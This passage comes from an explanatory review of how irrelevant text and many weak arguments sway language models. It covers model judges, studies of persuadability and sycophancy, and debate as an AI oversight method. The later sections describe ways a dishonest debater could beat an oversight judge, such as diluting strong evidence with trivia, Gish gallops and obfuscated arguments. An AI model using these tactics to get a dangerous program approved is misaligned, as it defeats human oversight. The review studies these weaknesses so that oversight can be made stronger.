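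Akimitsu found that models rated problems 0.18 points easier on a ten-point scale when the problems included an irrelevant passage. The models gave these ratings without solving the problems. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the ratings give no sign that the models treated the passage as a reason for doubt.

### Large amounts of unrelated text

Models often work with long documents or conversations, where most of the text may be irrelevant to the current request. *Security Knowledge Dilution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote code for 400 tasks. As unrelated technical material in the conversation grew from zero to 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the model's use of security features dropped by 47%. "Dilution" here means that the model left out precautions it knew how to include, not that a judgment became more moderate.

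The amount of irrelevant material and the length of the conversation increased together, so either could have caused the drop. Length alone can reduce accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted blank space between the facts of a problem and the question. With 30,000 tokens of it, GPT-4o's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 87.8% to 80.8%. The effect varied between models, and a Gemini model's accuracy on the same problems rose by 6.2 points.

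People who use AI because they cannot get a lawyer may bury the important facts in a long story, while the questions in legal benchmarks contain little besides those facts. With these users in mind, Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, took 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark based on law exams, and added sentences describing beautiful scenery. In one version, they put a block of 10 or 30 scenery sentences before the question and another block of the same size after it. In the other, they put two scenery sentences between consecutive sentences of the question and between consecutive answer choices.

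Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models. Accuracy generally fell in both versions, and the models' ranking changed. Lou and Shin expect irrelevant facts about a real dispute to do more harm, because scenery is easy to tell apart from law. Their expectation fits the earlier results on related text, but their own experiment is weak evidence. With 100 questions, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to ten points, so the changes in ranking could be due to chance. They also removed the line breaks from the version with blocks, which may have made the questions harder to follow.

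### How attention divides between tokens

One possible cause of distraction is the way language models combine information from different parts of a text. As a model processes a token, components known as attention heads give each available token a score for its relevance. Each head turns these scores into shares that add up to 100%, then takes an average of the information from all the tokens, weighted by their shares. The formula for the shares is called softmax:

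share of a token = e^(its score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) for all tokens)

Attention shares have a fixed total, so each extra token reduces the attention left for the others. The table shows the effect on one relevant token.

| Score of the relevant token | Number of other tokens | Score of each other token | Relevant token's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 13% |
| 7.3 | 1,000 | 0 | 60% |
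| 5 | 10 | 4 | 21% |

The third row shows that a model can make up for the extra text by learning to widen the gap between the relevant token's score and the others. With ten times as many irrelevant tokens, the relevant token needs a score only 2.3 higher to keep its share. But if the gap between scores is limited, enough extra text will make any token's share very small. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention spreads out in this way as the number of items grows.

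The last row suggests why related text is more distracting. Ten tokens that look almost as relevant as the right one take 79% of the attention, nearly as much as 1,000 plainly irrelevant tokens. *Make Each Token Count* (2026) proves more generally that severe loss of attention is unavoidable when many distracting tokens score close to the useful ones.

The calculation has the same form as the averaging rule that psychologists use to explain dilution in people, but this does not mean that models average evidence when they make judgments. A model adds together the outputs of many attention heads in many layers and processes them further. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also use attention, yet they combined independent reports almost perfectly in the puzzles by Shao and colleagues.

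*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that lost attention causes errors. The researchers trained a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to find the document that answers a query in a collection placed entirely in its prompt. On one set of queries, the model chose the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents but 0.2% of the time from 10,000. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual attention heads still gave that document the highest score more often than the model chose it. Like the model that could identify irrelevant sentences, this one had useful information that it did not use in its answer.

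Gollapudi and colleagues then changed the attention calculation to make the scores sharper as the collection grew and to limit how many documents some layers could attend to. Accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 20.0%. This is better evidence than a correlation because they intervened on attention.

A conventional search system built from the same small model fell from 95.5% to 20.2%, even though it does not have to spread attention over the whole collection. On this comparison, lost attention accounts for only about 20 points of the 96-point fall. Larger collections contain more documents that nearly match the query, which makes the task harder for any system. The small model had also trained on 256 documents at a time, so its training had never required scores sharp enough for 10,000.

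Evidence from ordinary question answering is weaker. Lee and colleagues found that a small reasoning model paid much more attention to irrelevant text when it got simple maths problems wrong than when it got them right. The attention may have caused the errors, or the model may have attended more to the irrelevant text because it was already failing to solve the problem.

Du and colleagues showed that competition for attention cannot be the whole explanation. In one experiment, they blocked the model from attending to any of the added tokens, and accuracy still fell by a similar amount. The only remaining difference from the short version was that the facts were farther from the question.

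Developers can change how models distribute attention. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a training method that raised the share of attention going to the prompt's content from 13.5% with standard training to 41.4%. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko and Pitorro (2025) replaced softmax with a formula that can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero attention. On some artificial tasks, their models handled texts up to 1,000 times longer than the texts they were trained on.

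### Filtering and other remedies

Most people who use a model cannot change its attention, but they can change the prompt. The simplest approach is to tell the model that it may ignore irrelevant information. Another is to collect 20 answers and take the most common one. Jiang and colleagues instead had the model look for irrelevant sentences, rewrite the problem without them, and then solve it. The table compares these methods on maths problems that models solved step by step.

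| Method | Source and model | Accuracy without the method | Accuracy with it | Accuracy on the original problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore | Shi and colleagues, Codex | 72.4% | 77.8% | 95.0% |
| Most common of 20 answers | Shi and colleagues, Codex | 72.4% | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| Instruction to ignore | Jiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.2% | 48.4% | 79.3% |
| Filtering first | Jiang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.2% | 74.9% | 79.3% |

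Telling a model to ignore irrelevant information does not reliably improve its answers. Jiang and colleagues found that this instruction lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompting method they tried. Wu and colleagues found that it helped only slightly. Jiang and colleagues suspect that their irrelevant sentences were so close to the topic that the instruction led the model to ignore useful information too.

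Filtering recovered 85% of the lost accuracy in the example above. Removing useless facts also worked for Kemmelmeier's participants. But the benefit varied a lot between models. With a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that accepts longer prompts, filtering raised accuracy from 55.2% to 64.8%, recovering only 42% of the loss.

These problems were also unusually easy to filter, because each contained a single irrelevant sentence. The model mistook useful information for the irrelevant sentence in only 2.2% of them. Lee and colleagues tested three more elaborate systems for organising and refining what a model reads, and none clearly helped. The systems often kept some irrelevant text and sometimes removed information that the model needed. Irrelevant text can mislead a language model when it filters, just as it can when it answers, because the model has to read the text in both cases.

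For long prompts, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer from a new, shorter prompt. This improved GPT-4o's already high results on a long-text benchmark by up to 4%.

Training can also help, depending on the method. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on problems that included irrelevant text. Training it to imitate worked examples lowered its average score with look-alike text from 24.6 to 16.7. Rewarding correct final answers raised the score to 31.5, and also rewarding the model for picking out the useful information raised it to 33.4. For a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the two rewards together raised the score only from 41.6 to 44.4.

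## Whether language-model judges count arguments or weigh them

Irrelevant text often gets into a prompt by accident, but a model judge also reads text that somebody wrote to persuade it. Developers use model judges to rank other models, pick the best of several answers and decide which answers to reward in training. Some judges compare two answers, some grade one at a time, and some read an argument for each side of a dispute. In all of these setups, the writer can add more points to an already strong argument.

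The effect of those extra points depends on how the judge combines them. Suppose side A has one argument worth 8 decibans and side B has one worth 6. A counting judge picks the side with more arguments, an averaging judge picks the side with the higher average strength, and an adding judge picks the side with the larger total. The table shows which side each judge picks when one side adds four weak but valid arguments, worth 0.4 decibans each.

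| Arguments | Counting | Averaging | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument each | Tie | A | A, by 2 decibans |
| Four weak arguments added to A's case | A | B | A, by 3.6 decibans |
| Four weak arguments added to B's case | B | A | A, by 0.4 decibans |

Adding up the strengths of the arguments is correct if the arguments are independent and the judge can infer nothing about what a side left out from the arguments it chose. Under this rule, weak arguments can decide a close dispute, and six of them would correctly put B ahead. Counting and adding both move the verdict towards the longer list, so a study that finds this shift rules out averaging but doesn't show that the judge is making a mistake.

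### How much length still matters

Early model judges often favoured longer answers, even when the extra length added nothing. Recent measurements of this bias differ. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on the standard MT-Bench questions, and all of them scored below 0.011 on its measure of length bias. It warns that this result comes from one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that wordiness still biased all five 2026 models it tested as judges. Position bias, a preference for an answer because it comes first or second, had almost disappeared from the same models.

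Part of the disagreement may come from what makes an answer longer. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two Gemini judges and a Llama judge favoured answers that were longer because they contained filler, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers, at −0.12. In other pairs, the shorter answer was missing some of its content, and every judge chose the complete one 88–100% of the time. Claude's preference is in the direction that averaging predicts, but marking an answer down for wasting the reader's time is also reasonable.

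Judges may respond to how informative an answer looks as well as to its length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined this in models that judge answers to questions about images. In one set of comparisons, the more informative-looking answer was the wrong choice 32% of the time, and the judges were right in more than 65% of cases. When the researchers raised that 32% to half, the judges' accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative-looking answer would have scored 68% and then 50%, close to the judges' actual scores.

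### Explanations that sound right

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept each answer the same and changed only its explanation. Fourteen judges saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, but no answer key. They labelled the answer definitely incorrect, probably incorrect, probably correct or definitely correct. The main test had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 questions and right for 84.

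| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points, about as much as an argument designed to persuade. Persuasive arguments with more rhetoric were no more effective than those with less.

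Explanations also made judges reject fewer correct answers, so Cai and colleagues separated a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its standard for accepting an answer. They used two formulas from signal detection theory, in which *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

ability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

standard = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

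With explanations, the judges became more lenient but not clearly better or worse at the task. Their average standard fell by 0.39 to 0.45, while their ability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which could be chance. As a result, overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a developer who checked only accuracy would hardly notice the greater leniency.

The average rejection rates also show how strong a verdict is as evidence. Without an explanation, judges accepted 76.7% of correct answers and 57.6% of wrong ones, so an acceptance had a likelihood ratio of 1.33 in favour of the answer being correct. With a plain justification, that ratio fell to 1.24. A rejection became stronger evidence that the answer was wrong, as its likelihood ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.4, but judges rejected fewer answers.

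Judges even accepted 36–39% of the answers they had earlier labelled definitely incorrect when a plausible explanation was added. Some of these verdicts might have changed on any second reading, so the researchers also tried an empty explanation, which had the form of an explanation but contained nothing about the question. With the empty explanation, judges accepted only 10% of the answers.

Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter overall, so extra text raised acceptance only when it looked like support for the particular answer. This is hard to explain if the judges simply reward length, but it fits judges that count apparent reasons without checking them against the image.

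Explanations copied from a different question made all 14 judges stricter and raised their rejection of correct answers by 30.7 points. This resembles the weak evidence effect, since text that was no evidence against the answer lowered belief in it. Although a judge might reasonably infer that someone who offers an irrelevant explanation has no good one, the judges' task was to check the answer against the image, which they could still do.

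Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, were exceptions to the main result. They rejected more wrong answers when these came with plausible explanations, although GPT-5.6 Luna became more lenient on a second set of questions. The effect was largest in the eight downloadable models, whose rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points. Warning the judges to be careful or having them solve the question first gave only limited protection, which varied between models.

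### The number of arguments in legal disputes

Each explanation in that study made a single case for a single answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave language-model judges competing cases and recorded how many arguments each case contained. They used 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed on every appeal, so there is no agreed right answer, and the study measures how much the advocates affected the verdicts rather than how often the verdicts were correct.

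Four models acted as advocates: GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote 1,200 submissions of up to 300 words. Suttle and Lillis then tested 20 judge set-ups, which paired versions of ten models with more and less reasoning. A judge read the facts and one submission for each side, always by different advocates, and named the winner. To measure how much the verdicts depended on the advocates, Suttle and Lillis calculated:

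persuadability = difference between the two advocates' wins ÷ (2 × number of trials)

The score is 0 if both advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Across all pairs of advocates, average scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won 58% to 70% of the time. In each judge's most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time.

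A low score can mean that a judge relies on its own analysis of the law, or that it cannot tell a good submission from a bad one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, but swapping the order of the two sides reversed 58% of its verdicts, compared with 11% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

The two kinds of judge also differed in one-sided trials, where a model first decided the case from the facts alone, then read GPT-5.1's submission for the losing side. When the second decision was in a fresh prompt, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict 82% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5.1 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with more reasoning. GPT-5 nano had seemed hard to persuade in two-sided disputes because the arguments on both sides swayed it.

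The format of the one-sided trials also affected how often verdicts changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with more reasoning, changed 11% of its verdicts when the submission was presented in a fresh prompt, but 55% when it was presented as a user's reply to the first verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A dispute between two advocates largely removes the problem, because there is no single user for the judge to agree with.

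### Were the winning submissions better?

To test whether the model judges were responding to quality, two law graduates compared 180 pairs of submissions and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a court. They agreed on 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The graduates agreed too little for their ratings to show whether the model judges recognised strong arguments.

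There is better evidence that legal content had some effect. Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against another copy of itself, and gave only one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, although its share of wins was usually below 61%. Persuadability also tended to be higher for American cases than for Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, so we would expect this pattern if they need legal knowledge to recognise a good argument. However, the differences between countries were significant for only 13 of the 40 combinations of judge and condition.

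### Longer lists and shorter arguments

Suttle and Lillis used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count the separate points in each submission. Claude made the most points as an advocate, averaging 4.3, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.1, 3.7 for GPT-4o and 3.5 for Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows how often the submission with more points won, for seven of the ten pairs of judges.

| Judge | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
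|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.9% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 53.1% | 54.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45.5% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The longer list won more often with 15 of the 20 judges, but the difference between longer and shorter lists was significant for only eight of the 20. Five of those eight favoured the longer list: the four Qwen judges and GPT-5 nano with more reasoning. The other three, both versions of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 with less reasoning, favoured the shorter one. A regression using the exact number of points found a significant effect for 12 judges, ten of which favoured longer lists. For the Qwen judges, each extra point multiplied a list's odds of winning by about 1.4, which raises an even chance to 58%. For Gemini 3 Pro with less reasoning, each extra point multiplied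 the odds by 0.79, which lowers an even chance to 44%.

Qwen may have favoured longer lists because it counts arguments, or because it adds up their strength, which would be a correct response to more evidence. Averaging would explain Gemini's preference for shorter lists only if the extra points were weaker than the rest, and Suttle and Lillis did not measure the strength of individual points.

The word limit also complicates the comparison, because adding a point leaves fewer words for the others, which would not happen in a debate without a limit. If advocates used all 300 words, Claude had about 70 words for each point and Gemini about 85. A judge that preferred Gemini's shorter lists might have been responding to better-developed arguments.

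Judges could also have favoured their own style. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the shortest lists and preferred short ones, while Claude wrote the longest and, in the regression, preferred long ones. Self-preference cannot explain the results for Qwen, because it was not an advocate.

The counts are uncertain. Two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions and gave the same count for only one, mostly because one of them divided the text more finely. Claude's counts correlated at 0.55 with the final human counts. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller, so the true effect of the number of points could be larger than reported.

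The variety of arguments mattered less than their number, if it mattered at all. Suttle and Lillis sorted arguments into four types: the wording of a law, its purpose, its place in the wider legal system, and earlier decisions. Submissions that used more than one type did slightly better than expected with 15 of the 20 judges, but the difference was significant for only three and never exceeded 4%.

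Submissions that argued mainly from a law's wording did better than those that argued mainly from its purpose. Suttle and Lillis point out that advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them. If so, arguing from purpose is a sign of a weak case rather than the cause of a loss. A judge could likewise infer that any advocate who leads with a minor point has a weak case. But GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main argument in 36% of its submissions, compared with 55–66% for the others, which suggests that the choice of argument had some effect of its own.

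An experiment to distinguish counting from weighing would have to add weak points to a strong submission, leaving the original points unchanged and setting no word limit. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to deliberately varying the number of arguments. In one general-knowledge example, many superficially plausible arguments swayed GPT-4o more than appeals to authority did. But because this compares two kinds of persuasion, it doesn't show that many weak arguments work better than a few.

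### Rebuttals with more reasoning

More reasoning can make even a wrong rebuttal persuasive. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a different answer from another model. The challenge contained the other model's full reasoning, about half the sentences of that reasoning, or only the answer.

| Content of the challenge | Changed when first answer was right | Changed when first answer was wrong | Changed overall |
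|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% | 56.1% |
| Half the reasoning | 34.3% | 51.9% | 43.3% |
| Answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% | 24.1% |

Removing half the sentences makes an argument less coherent as well as shorter, so these figures do not isolate the effect of length. Quality also made a difference. When another model scored a sample of the arguments out of 25, successful rebuttals averaged 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning, and unsuccessful ones averaged 2.6 points lower. Reasoning was not necessary, however, since one kind of casual rebuttal that gave none changed more answers than the full reasoning did.

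Models were less easily swayed when they compared the two answers side by side, changing 43.6% of their answers instead of 56.1%. They also corrected slightly more mistakes for each right answer they abandoned. GPT-4o mini was the only one of the eight models that changed its answer more often in the side-by-side format.

These experiments make rebuttals look more useful than they would usually be, because Kim and Khashabi chose questions so that about half the original answers were wrong. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions that shows why this matters. If *a* is the share of answers that are right at first, *b* the share of wrong answers that a model changes and *h* the share of right answers it changes, then:

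change in accuracy = (1 − a) × b − a × h

A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves if it changes more of its wrong answers than its right ones. At 90%, it has to change wrong answers at nine times the rate of right ones to keep its accuracy from falling. If it then faced a correct challenge to every wrong answer and a wrong challenge to every right one, the rates for full reasoning in the table would reduce its accuracy by 34 percentage points.

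In Tang and Lin's main experiment, five models answered questions about medicine, science and law from written evidence. The researchers then told the models that an assistant with relevant expertise disagreed, but gave no reasons. Accuracy fell by 1.9 to 16.1 points. In another test, adding a short argument to the expert's disagreement raised the rate at which models changed their answers by 12.7 to 35.6 points. That estimate is rough because the amount of filler in the prompt changed too. Tang and Lin tested four newer models separately, and only Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answers selectively enough to avoid losing accuracy.

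### Several judges instead of one

If one judge is easily swayed, several might correct each other. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* by measuring consistency. They collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. Their instability score is the share of pairs for which the two verdicts differed. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, scored 0.25 when the answers were similar in quality.

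Combining the separate verdicts of three different models usually gave more consistent results than the best of the three alone. The improvement was small for strong models and up to 15% for weaker ones. Discussion often made the results less consistent. Feng and colleagues used ChatEval, a system in which copies of one model play different roles and read each other's arguments before deciding.

| Model | Answers compared | Instability alone | Instability after discussion |
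|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Clearly different in quality | 0.129 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3-4B | Similar in quality | 0.386 | 0.651 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Clearly different in quality | 0.180 | 0.261 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Similar in quality | 0.649 | 0.518 |

The improvement in the last row may not be real. In the study's main results, the same model judging alone scored 0.413 on similar answers, better than its score after discussion. Changing the roles, the number of rounds or the way the copies exchanged arguments did not make discussion better than a single judge.

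Separate verdicts work like independent evidence because one judge's accidental error is unlikely to affect another's verdict. In a discussion, one judge's plausible mistake becomes an argument that the others read, and copies of the same model are likely to find the same mistakes plausible. The comparison does not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of using copies, and the discussion results cover only two fairly small models. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy, though a judge that contradicts itself must be wrong at least some of the time.

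Feng and colleagues had more success when they had a judge first write down its criteria for a question and then apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced instability by 16.1%. They infer that a judge's criteria otherwise vary with the answers it is comparing.

### A weak argument on its own

None of these studies directly tests the weak evidence effect, in which a single weak argument for a claim lowers belief in it. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* cites the human research on the effect but varies the order in which models read the evidence. The models read evidence from trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, with either the most or the least incriminating part first.

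When instructed to use Bayes' rule, GPT-5 convicted 87.0% of defendants after reading the most incriminating part first and 21.9% after reading the least incriminating part first. The lower rate may not reflect a weak evidence effect, because the least incriminating part could include evidence of innocence. Testing for the effect would require one judgment before any evidence and another after a single item that weakly suggested guilt.

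The study suggests that models discount weak evidence that conflicts with an earlier impression. Such discounting does not explain why convictions fell after weak evidence, because a model that discounted it should have stayed close to its first verdict.

*Confident but Conflicted* (2026) has the result closest to a weak evidence effect. It varied the authority of a source and the quality of the evidence the source cited for a claim. Weak evidence from a source with little authority moved Grok two points away from claims about sweeteners, fasting and the keto diet. Similar evidence moved Qwen towards the keto claim by 3.3 points, while strong evidence from the World Health Organization had almost no effect on Qwen or moved it slightly the other way.

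Grok could be responding to the source rather than to the evidence. Barnett and colleagues' stick game would separate these two possibilities, because the judge does not have to trust the source about the length of a stick.

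## Whether many weak arguments can win a debate held for oversight

The legal disputes that Suttle and Lillis staged between AI advocates resemble debate, a proposed method of oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge, which can be a person or a weaker model. Developers can use the verdict to check an answer or to reward the winner during training. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer unopposed. In many experiments, that answer is wrong half the time.

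A debater with a poor case may still have many minor points, and making them might help the debater if the judge averages or counts arguments. The main debate experiments have not varied the number of weak arguments, so nobody has measured this risk directly. But we can calculate how different kinds of judge should respond to weak arguments, and the experiments offer some indirect evidence.

### Why honesty should have an advantage

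Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as an oversight method in *AI safety via debate*. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, two debaters who each try to win should both end up telling the truth.

In their example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind, so the judge needs to settle only the last point.

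In the example debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, neither debater lists every advantage of either place. Irving and colleagues argue that the best strategy is to pursue a single line of argument, because a debater who switches arguments has in effect admitted defeat. The judge would then have no list of strong and weak points to combine, so dilution would not arise.

They support this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a proposed answer can settle only the problems in a class called NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE, which is probably much larger and includes perfect play in Go with a limited number of moves. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final step.

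They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time, with the honest program arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge, an image classifier, identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest program won 88.9% of the six-pixel debates. Each program revealed three pixels, so the experiment did not test whether one side could win by supplying more evidence than the other.

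Irving and colleagues acknowledged that many questions can't be settled by a single point. Deciding whether a company's accounts hide a fraud, for example, may require weighing a dozen facts that each prove little. They were unsure whether debate would give the right result in such cases, and noted that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Dilution is one way a judge could get such arguments wrong.

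### One strong argument against five weak ones

Suppose side A has one argument with a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of its answer. Side B has five arguments for the opposite answer, each with a ratio of 1.2. All six arguments are true and independent, and the judge starts at 50%.

A Bayesian judge divides 9 by 1.2 five times, which leaves odds of 3.6 to 1 for A, or 78%. An averaging judge gives equal weight to every argument and to a neutral starting impression of 50. This judge scores A's strong argument at 90 and each of B's arguments at 45, and would score a weak argument for A at 55. A counting judge picks the side with more arguments.

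| Arguments | Bayesian judge's probability for A | Averaging judge's probability for A | Counting judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's strong argument alone | 90% | 70% | A, 1 to 0 |
| B adds five weak arguments | 78% | 52% | B, 5 to 1 |
| B adds five irrelevant facts | 90% | 56% | B, 5 to 1, if the judge counts them |
| A adds five weak arguments instead | 96% | 59% | A, 6 to 0 |
| Both sides add five weak arguments | 90% | 53% | A, 6 to 5 |

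B's weak arguments lower the averaging judge's probability by 18 percentage points. Five irrelevant facts would lower it by 14, so most of the drop comes from the number of arguments B makes rather than their content.

With an averaging judge, A cannot undo the damage by adding weak arguments of its own. If A speaks alone, five weak supporting arguments lower the judge's probability for A's side from 70% to 59%. If B has already made five weak arguments, A's five raise it only slightly, from 52% to 53%. With a Bayesian judge, they would raise it from 78% back to 90%.

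Dilution weakens A's case without proving B's. However many weak arguments B adds, the averaging judge's probability for A never falls below 45%, so B cannot make this judge confident of the wrong answer. B can still win if the judge has to choose a side, because nine weak arguments would lower the average to 49.5%, even though the correct probability for A would still be 64%. A Bayesian judge would not switch to B until the thirteenth weak argument, when B's arguments would outweigh A's.

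These figures do not account for the fact that debaters choose their arguments. A judge who considers this might take B's five weak points as evidence that B has nothing better, and become more confident in A.

### Who has to prove the case

Dilution mostly moves a judge towards uncertainty, so its effect depends on what happens when the judge is uncertain. Suppose a judge will accept A's answer only at 65% or above. A's strong argument alone takes the averaging judge to 70%, which is enough. B's five weak arguments then lower the probability that A is right to 52%, and A loses, though a Bayesian judge would still accept A's answer. If B had to reach 65% instead, its weak arguments would not be enough, because they could never take the averaging judge above 55% for B.

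For example, suppose A argues that an AI-written program has a hidden security flaw, and B argues that it is safe. If A has to prove that the flaw exists, B could get a dangerous program approved by surrounding A's evidence with trivia. If B has to prove that the program is safe, trivia would not be enough. However, A could then block a safe program by diluting B's evidence. That mistake wastes useful work, but developers would usually prefer it to approving a dangerous program.

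Training can reward dilution even when the dilution doesn't change the winner. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published experiments on debate in 2026, scored debaters by the probability the judge gave to their being right. Under that scoring, B would gain 18 points by diluting A's argument, even though the averaging judge would still slightly favour A.

### Other ways to win by volume

A debater can also make more claims than an opponent has time to answer. People call this a Gish gallop, after Duane Gish, a creationist known for it in public debates. A false claim may take ten words to state and fifty to refute, so the opponent leaves most of the claims unanswered, and the audience may take that as agreement.

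Competitive debate can encourage debaters to make many weak arguments, because their opponents lose credit for points they fail to answer. Irving and colleagues propose the opposite rule for AI debate, in which exposing a flaw in one argument is enough to defeat an opponent who made several. Each additional claim then increases the risk of losing. If each claim has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, a debater who makes six claims has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake that the opponent could expose. However, the judge may find the rule hard to follow. If a debater makes one moving point and another that the opponent shows to be misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one.

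The rule offers little protection against the five weak arguments in the example. They are all true, so A has no mistake to expose and can only object that they prove very little. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only for claiming too much. They thought this would need experiments before anyone relied on it.

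Obfuscated arguments are harder to answer. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) use the term for a long argument in which a few steps are wrong but neither debater can tell which ones. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being mistaken. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge cannot easily tell the two situations apart.

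Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that has prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has none below a certain size and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number has factors, so at least one claim must be false. But the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and that could take an impractical amount of computing. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would make a debate fail, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They found less obvious cases in debates between people about physics.

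| | Many weak arguments | Gish gallop | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the claims true? | Yes | Many are not | Nearly all are |
| Could the opponent refute them with more time? | No, because they contain no mistake | Yes | Not in any practical amount of time |
| How the judge goes wrong | Combines the evidence badly | Takes unanswered claims as true | Trusts the conclusion because nobody found a mistake |

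More time solves only the Gish gallop. It could make dilution worse, because both debaters would have room for more minor points.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a form of debate to deal with obfuscated arguments. In earlier versions, one debater broke an argument into smaller claims and the other had to choose a false one to challenge. The new version no longer requires the opponent to find the false claim:

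1. The prover, Alice, divides her argument into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The two then debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one simple enough for the judge to check.

If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins. In the example of the large number, Bob could give each of Alice's two claims a probability of about 50%. Like Bob, Alice does not know the factors, so she could not show that either figure was too low.

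Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, meaning small changes in the probabilities of its claims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion.

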